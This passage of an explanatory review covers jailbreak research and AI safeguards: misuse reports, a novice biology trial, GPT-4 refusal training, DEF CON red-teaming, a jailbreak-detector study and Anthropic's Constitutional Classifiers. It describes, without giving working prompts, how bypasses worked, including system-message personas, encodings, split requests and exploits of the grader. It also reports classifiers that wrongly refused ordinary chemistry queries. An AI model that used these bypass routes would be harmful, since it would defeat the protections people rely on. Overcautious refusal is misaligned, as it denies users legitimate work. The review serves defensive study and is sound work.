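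In the OpenAI cases, people mostly got what they wanted with requests that looked ordinary, as Derner and Batistič had with their pay-rise email. The model refused to write the malware developer's whole program, and he probably assembled it from parts that the model did write. This was arguably not a bypass, because no safeguard was meant to withhold the parts, but the result was much the same. The forged bar association membership cards are harder to regard as ordinary content, and OpenAI does not explain how the scammers obtained them.

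The Japanese case shows that a refusal may not prevent harm even when the user fails to bypass it. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the prime minister, and it refused. He later asked it to edit status reports, which suggest that the campaign went ahead without OpenAI's model.

AI-written text did not guarantee an audience either. OpenAI found that some posts in a batch got tens of thousands of views while others got almost none, and thought the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the use of AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate campaign that apparently reached few people.

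OpenAI and Anthropic differ on how much their models helped attackers. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that it found no evidence of new offensive capabilities in the cyber cases it investigated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) had already described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that individuals were running hacking campaigns that had required many skilled people a year earlier. Both companies may be right, because they looked at different users and models.

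People have also changed how they use the models. About 80 percent of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had used Claude Code, a programming tool that can carry out tasks on a computer. The share of accounts they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent within the year, though better detection may explain part of the increase. When a model carries out an intrusion itself, rating the usefulness of its written answers misses much of the harm.

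These reports cannot show what share of misuse depends on a bypass. The companies see only the misuse they detect, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases are not typical, and Guru's team selected accounts with enough detail to classify. OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying that its refusals worked. Still, the cases OpenAI published suggest that much of the known fraud and propaganda would get past a safeguard against jailbreak prompts.

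### A laboratory trial with novices

Some harmful tasks also require skills that a written answer can't easily supply. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that resembled the steps for producing a virus. Seventy-six of them could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

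Four people with language models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. So few people succeeded that the comparison is largely inconclusive. The 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 percent. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

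Other results suggest that the models gave some help. In growing cells, the easiest core task, 68.8 percent of people succeeded with language models and 55.3 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without. In an analysis of all five tasks together, the estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with models as without, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

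The conversations help explain why the benefit was not larger. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for another core task they often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to notice such mistakes or to ask the right follow-up question. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show manual techniques that are hard to describe in words.

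The trial measured what people achieved with the models when the providers' safety classifiers were off, not whether they could get past a refusal. It is relevant to the early studies because a bypass can provide at most access to answers, and that access did not clearly raise the rate of success at a difficult practical task. This finding applies to novices using models from mid-2025. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people with more training would probably get more out of them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

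## What later safeguards took from these studies

OpenAI first described its defences against jailbreak prompts in the GPT-4 system card, which came out in March 2023, before most of the early studies. Liu's bulk test appeared two months later and the first version of Shen's forum study five months later, so neither can have influenced the card. Kang and colleagues had reported their bypasses to OpenAI in January, early enough to influence it, but only the timing suggests a link. OpenAI also had its own sources, including its users' conversations and people it had asked to attack the model.

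### OpenAI's first response

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. On sensitive subjects such as medical advice and self-harm, its replies followed company policy 29 percent more often. OpenAI measured this on its own set of difficult prompts. In outside tests, Liu's team found that GPT-4 refused direct requests much more reliably than GPT-3.5, but Shen's team did not. The size of the improvement evidently depended on the requests.

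OpenAI had added a step to RLHF. For some training prompts, a copy of GPT-4 used written rules to classify each reply, for example as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. The training rewarded refusals of requests known to be harmful and answers to requests known to be safe. OpenAI also had its models rewrite disallowed requests into harmless ones that were as similar as possible, and trained GPT-4 to answer these. An early version of GPT-4 had refused innocent requests and hedged too much, so OpenAI was trying to reduce both kinds of error.

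To counter jailbreak prompts, OpenAI had labellers try to get around the model's intended behaviour and rank its replies. Training on these rankings helped, but OpenAI wrote that it did not fully solve the problem. The card showed two bypasses that still worked on the launch version. One used the system message, the API field in which Deshpande's team had set its personas. On its launch page, *GPT-4*, OpenAI called system messages the easiest way to jailbreak the model.

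OpenAI recommended combining trained refusals with other protections, such as monitoring and product design. It could warn, suspend or ban users who repeatedly broke the rules. In a later revision of the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI acknowledged that the model sometimes refused a request in English but not in an unusual encoding, the kind of gap that Wei and colleagues had called mismatched generalisation.

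### A public test at DEF CON

In August 2023, 2,244 people tested chatbots from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The event took place less than three months after Liu's bulk test appeared, but that alone doesn't show that the studies prompted it, since preparations for an event of this size had probably begun earlier.

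The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, list 17,469 conversations, 6,384 submissions and 2,702 accepted submissions. They give the acceptance rate as 45.39 percent, but the counts yield a lower figure:

accepted / submitted = 2,702 / 6,384 = 42.3%

accepted / conversations = 2,702 / 17,469 = 15.5%

Neither percentage is comparable with the attack success rates in the bulk tests, because participants presumably submitted only what they thought had worked, and a person could spend several conversations on one attempt.

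Some of the failures also did not involve disallowed content. ITPro Today describes an example from the organisers' later report in which a chatbot wrote about Qatar's large reserves of iron ore, although Qatar is not a significant producer. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote that report, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate prompts and more about chatbots that confirm people's misconceptions. NewsGuard's later audits of false news similarly found that an honest user could receive a false answer.

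OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* notes that the organisers made the conversations available to researchers. For the next challenge, they asked participants to find flaws that a model's published documentation had missed. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a winner's account published by a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a move beyond one-off jailbreaks. Participants now had to show that the developer's description of the model was wrong, and one chance success is seldom enough to show that.

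### Training on known jailbreak prompts

In *LLM Security* (2025), Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal divide defences into prevention and detection. Training a chatbot to refuse jailbreak prompts is prevention, while an external filter detects them.

To train against known prompts, a provider collects them, pairs each with many disallowed requests and rewards the model for refusing. It also needs to pair them with harmless questions and reward the model for answering. Without the harmless questions, the model may learn to refuse because of the text around the question, as the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 did in Shen's test.

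It is uncertain whether OpenAI used the researchers' collections for this. The GPT-4 system card says that some training prompts came from "other internal or public datasets" but doesn't name them. Shen's prompts seldom worked on the November snapshot, three months after the team first published its collection, but the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI used the prompts.

### Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's

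Many of the 2023 prompts claimed that the chatbot's restrictions no longer applied. A model that gives every instruction the same authority has no sound basis for rejecting that claim. OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec therefore ranks the company's rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's instructions above the user's.

To teach a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, a provider labels each part of the conversation with its author. It then writes training examples in which a user's instruction contradicts the developer's, and rewards the model for following the developer. It also includes examples without a conflict, so that the model still does what users ask in ordinary conversations.

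The ranking gives the model a rule for one of the conflicts that Wei and colleagues described, between following an instruction and refusing. It should help most against what Liu's team called privilege escalation, in which users claim rights they don't have. But such prompts were already much less effective on the June 2023 snapshots, well before OpenAI published the ranking. The link to the studies again rests on timing and subject. OpenAI also had its own reason to act, since it knew in March 2023 how easily a system message could change the model's behaviour.

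Ranking instructions has no effect when they don't conflict. Derner and Batistič obtained the pay-rise email with a request that contradicted no rule the model could recognise. Ranking also doesn't protect a user from a developer who has set a hostile persona, unless one of the company's own rules forbids the result.

### Why a fixed detector gets worse

JailbreaksOverTime, a test set for programs that detect jailbreak prompts, is the clearest reuse of the 2023 collections. Piet and colleagues built it from Shen's collection and from Jailbreak Chat, the website that supplied Liu's 78 prompts. They also took some of their disallowed questions from Shen's team. The set covers February to December 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones.

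About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts are repeated draws from only 76 texts on Jailbreak Chat. The researchers simulated ten uses a day. On average, half were by a novice, whose chance of picking a prompt was proportional to its net votes, and half were by an experienced user, who picked one whose votes were rising. The other 900 or so prompts came from Shen's collection, after the researchers discarded most of its entries, such as role-play stories written for a single purpose.

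They then fine-tuned a small language model to recognise jailbreak prompts. The jailbreak prompts in the set changed over the year, and a detector trained only on the first month missed more and more of them. The researchers compared it with detectors that they retrained every week, and set each to raise false alarms on a fixed share of harmless prompts:

| Training of the detector | Caught with 1% false alarms | Caught with 0.1% false alarms |
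|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with correct labels for every new prompt | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

In the last row, each week's detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained the next detector on those labels. This worked as well as training on correct labels because the prompts changed slowly enough for the old detector to recognise most of the new ones. It worked less well when the researchers started with one week of correctly labelled data instead of a month. At a false alarm rate of 0.3 percent, that detector caught 97.3 percent, compared with 99.8 percent for one that kept receiving correct labels.

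Even a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent can produce many false alarms. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak prompt, then among a million prompts the best detector would catch 997 of the 1,000 jailbreak prompts and flag 999 harmless ones, so about half of the prompts it flagged would be harmless.

The detection rates are also better than a provider should expect in practice. The 76 website texts appear about 39 times each on average, with different questions, so the detector had often seen the same text in an earlier week. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it. They tried two kinds of machine-generated attack that were absent from the collection. Among the attacks that had produced harmful replies, the retrained detector caught only 14 percent of one kind and 10 percent of the other.

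For unfamiliar attacks, they proposed a different check, based on what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. If a reply appears harmful, a program separates the reusable text from the question and combines it with ten other disallowed questions, each about a different kind of harm. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, it classifies the text as a jailbreak prompt. This check caught 79 and 51 percent of the same two kinds of attack. It was less accurate than the retrained detector on ordinary forum prompts, and it can start only after a harmful reply, so it is more useful for finding new jailbreak prompts than for blocking them.

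### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) cites Shen's study and gives the DAN prompt, which that study had documented, as an example of a universal jailbreak. This is a method that reliably gets detailed answers to the great majority of disallowed requests in one field. The team, which worked at Anthropic, wanted to prevent such jailbreaks and was mainly concerned with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

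Their safeguard consists of two external filters, both of them language models that the team fine-tuned as classifiers. They built it in four steps:

1. People write a list of rules, the "constitution", that describes permitted and forbidden content. Explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, for example, while helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model without training to refuse writes requests and replies of both kinds.
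3. Programs vary these texts by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques. Another model invents further attacks, an approach the team credits to Perez and colleagues' work from 2022.
4. The team trains one classifier on users' inputs and another on the chatbot's outputs, along with a large supply of harmless text.

After each token the chatbot produces, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. Users therefore don't have to wait while the classifier checks the whole reply.

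This design addresses several weaknesses of the 2023 filters. OpenAI's public filter had no categories for malware or fraud, whereas Anthropic can add a subject by changing the rules and generating new training data. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of variation all improved detection. The finding about size supports Wei's view that a weak safeguard can't protect a capable model, although Anthropic's later version used classifiers smaller than the model they guarded.

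### Months of attacks on a prototype

To test a prototype safeguard, Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 took part actively. They received ten disallowed questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that got answers to all of them. A program compared each answer with answers from a model without safeguards. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail, a stricter test than most of the early studies used.

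The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90 percent confidence interval, 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained a method that worked on all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six questions at the half-detail standard. At the full-detail standard, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

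Many of the best results exploited the grading program instead of the classifiers. Some participants made their questions more benign, and others obtained answers that scored well only because they were very long. The test also exposed an error in how the system was set up that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had reacted. Early researchers who could only read replies could not have told such a fault from a weakness in the model.

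Sharma and colleagues then replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts on different versions of the system. The attack success rate was about 16 percent for a model without safety training and 14 percent for one with it. An input classifier lowered the rate to 2 percent, and both classifiers together lowered it to 0.5 percent. The first two rates are low because participants had often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. The comparison still suggests that safety training did little to stop people who were trying hard.

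The test showed that strong resistance to bypass attempts was possible, but the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website. That refusal rate was too high for a commercial product.

### A version people could use, and a public challenge

Anthropic then trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of permitted content, this time only for chemical weapons. It tested them with automated attacks instead of human testers, using techniques from the published literature, including HarmBench and the work of Souly's team. Shared test sets from academic research were now part of a company's design process. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the attack success rate as 86 percent without the classifiers and 4.4 percent with them.

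The refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to get a system of this kind to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

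The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants got immediate automated feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week. But most participants presumably had less time and money than a determined criminal group.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown a worrying gap. Anthropic's reason for its choice was that making such weapons takes many steps and that a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful participant. If an attacker has a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each step, the chance of detailed answers to all N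 steps is

0.6^N, or about 0.6 percent for ten steps

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the attacker can't look up a missing step in a textbook. The argument is reasonable when applied to weapons that take many steps to make. It doesn't apply to phishing emails or propaganda, where the user may want only one answer, and Willison's objection is right in those cases.

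### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing at Anthropic found. The input classifier could miss a request whose parts looked harmless separately. The output classifier could miss an answer that made sense only to someone who had read the question. Both weaknesses arose because each classifier checked only part of the conversation.

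Such attacks also made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent correctly in normal use, but 32.3 and 49 percent under two such attacks. This agrees with Souly's finding that disguised requests tend to produce worse answers. The researchers worried that, because the two attacks differed so much, someone could find a third that reduced the model's abilities less.

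They replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the reply together with the question. This took 50 percent more computing power. To reduce that, they then had a lightweight classifier check everything and pass only suspicious conversations to a better one. The lightweight classifier could raise false alarms fairly often, because they led to a second check rather than a refusal.

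In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

probability of harm = σ(W · ψ + b)

ψ stands for the model's internal numbers, W and b for the probe's learned parameters, and σ for the function that turns a score into a probability. The model has already computed ψ, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the researchers' example, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. When the probe flags a conversation, a separate classifier also checks it, and the system combines the two scores.

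Paid testers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk bypass if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | High-risk bypasses found | Test queries | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
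| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

These costs are relative to the earlier classifiers, not to the chatbot. If the earlier classifiers still added about 23.7 percent to the cost of running the chatbot, the final version would add less than 1 percent. This estimate is rough because the earlier system in this comparison used different models from the system in the 2025 paper.

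The final version certainly uses less computing power, but it is less certain that it is more robust. Testers found one high-risk bypass in the final version and 13 in the earliest, but they sent the earliest about three and a half times as many queries. If both systems were equally easy to bypass, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would still occur about 15 percent of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests. The results better support the conclusion that the final version appears no weaker than a system that used nearly 30 times as much computing power.

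### What legitimate users pay

The share of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's classifiers refused fell from about 44 percent with the prototype to 0.05 percent, or one query in 2,000, with the final system. Cunningham and colleagues measured the lower figure in December 2025 on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran the classifiers in the background, recording which queries would have been refused without blocking any. Some of those queries may have been real attempts to get forbidden content, so the share of wrongly refused queries could be even lower.

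The researchers compare this 0.05 percent refusal rate with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper, but in their own table, the earlier type of system refused 0.073 percent of queries. Compared with that figure, refusals fell by about a third. The exchange classifier and the two-stage system both refused fewer queries than the final version.

The average is also a poor measure of the effect on the people most likely to be refused. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. If 1 percent of all queries concerned chemistry or biology and every wrongful refusal fell on them, an overall rate of 0.05 percent would mean that the system wrongly refused 5 percent of those queries. A student or laboratory worker might find that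 rate hard to accept, even though most other users would never notice the classifiers.

A provider can move the threshold, but it still has to trade off blocking harmful requests against refusing ordinary ones. A broader list of forbidden subjects also leads to more refusals of ordinary traffic. When Sharma's team applied its improved method to the wider range of weapons that the prototype had covered, the method refused about 1.74 percent of ordinary traffic, more than four times the increase for chemical weapons alone.

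### Robustness in 2026

For the best-protected subjects, a bypass now takes far more work than it did in 2023. Kang and colleagues needed fewer than ten attempts to make a prompt work on ChatGPT. In Anthropic's tests, testers estimated that each universal bypass they found for the earlier type of classifier took an average of 27 hours. The only one found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Testers attacked the final version for about 1,736 hours without finding a universal bypass, though one tester found a high-risk bypass after 30 hours.

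Those hours are for participants in Anthropic's bounty programme. Experts outside the programme found universal bypasses for the two-stage system, with considerable effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI also tested versions of the classifiers, but the published rates come from Anthropic's programme. Anthropic designed the safeguard, chose the questions and set the standard for success, so an independent test with published counts would be more convincing. The tests also predate several newer models, which may give more detailed answers once somebody bypasses the safeguards.

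Protection varies much more across subjects. Anthropic trained these classifiers to detect content about weapons of mass destruction, so their results don't measure protection against fraud, hateful text or ordinary malware. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar two-stage system at OpenAI, in which a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns a high-risk subject such as biology. Companies have concentrated their most resource-intensive safeguards on rare but catastrophic harms. Most of the 2023 studies measured harms that are more common and harder to define. Misuse cases OpenAI has published since then suggest that people can often get help with fraud by making requests that look ordinary.

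Open models are harder to protect because external filters run on the provider's computers. Someone who downloads a model can run it without a filter, even if the developer recommends one. Only the trained refusals come with the model, and the new owner can remove those too. OpenAI noted in 2023 that fine-tuning changes how a model behaves but leaves its capabilities in place. A user who fine-tunes an open model to answer everything therefore doesn't need a jailbreak prompt. Testing the same model on a company's website can't show how safe it would be on that user's computer.
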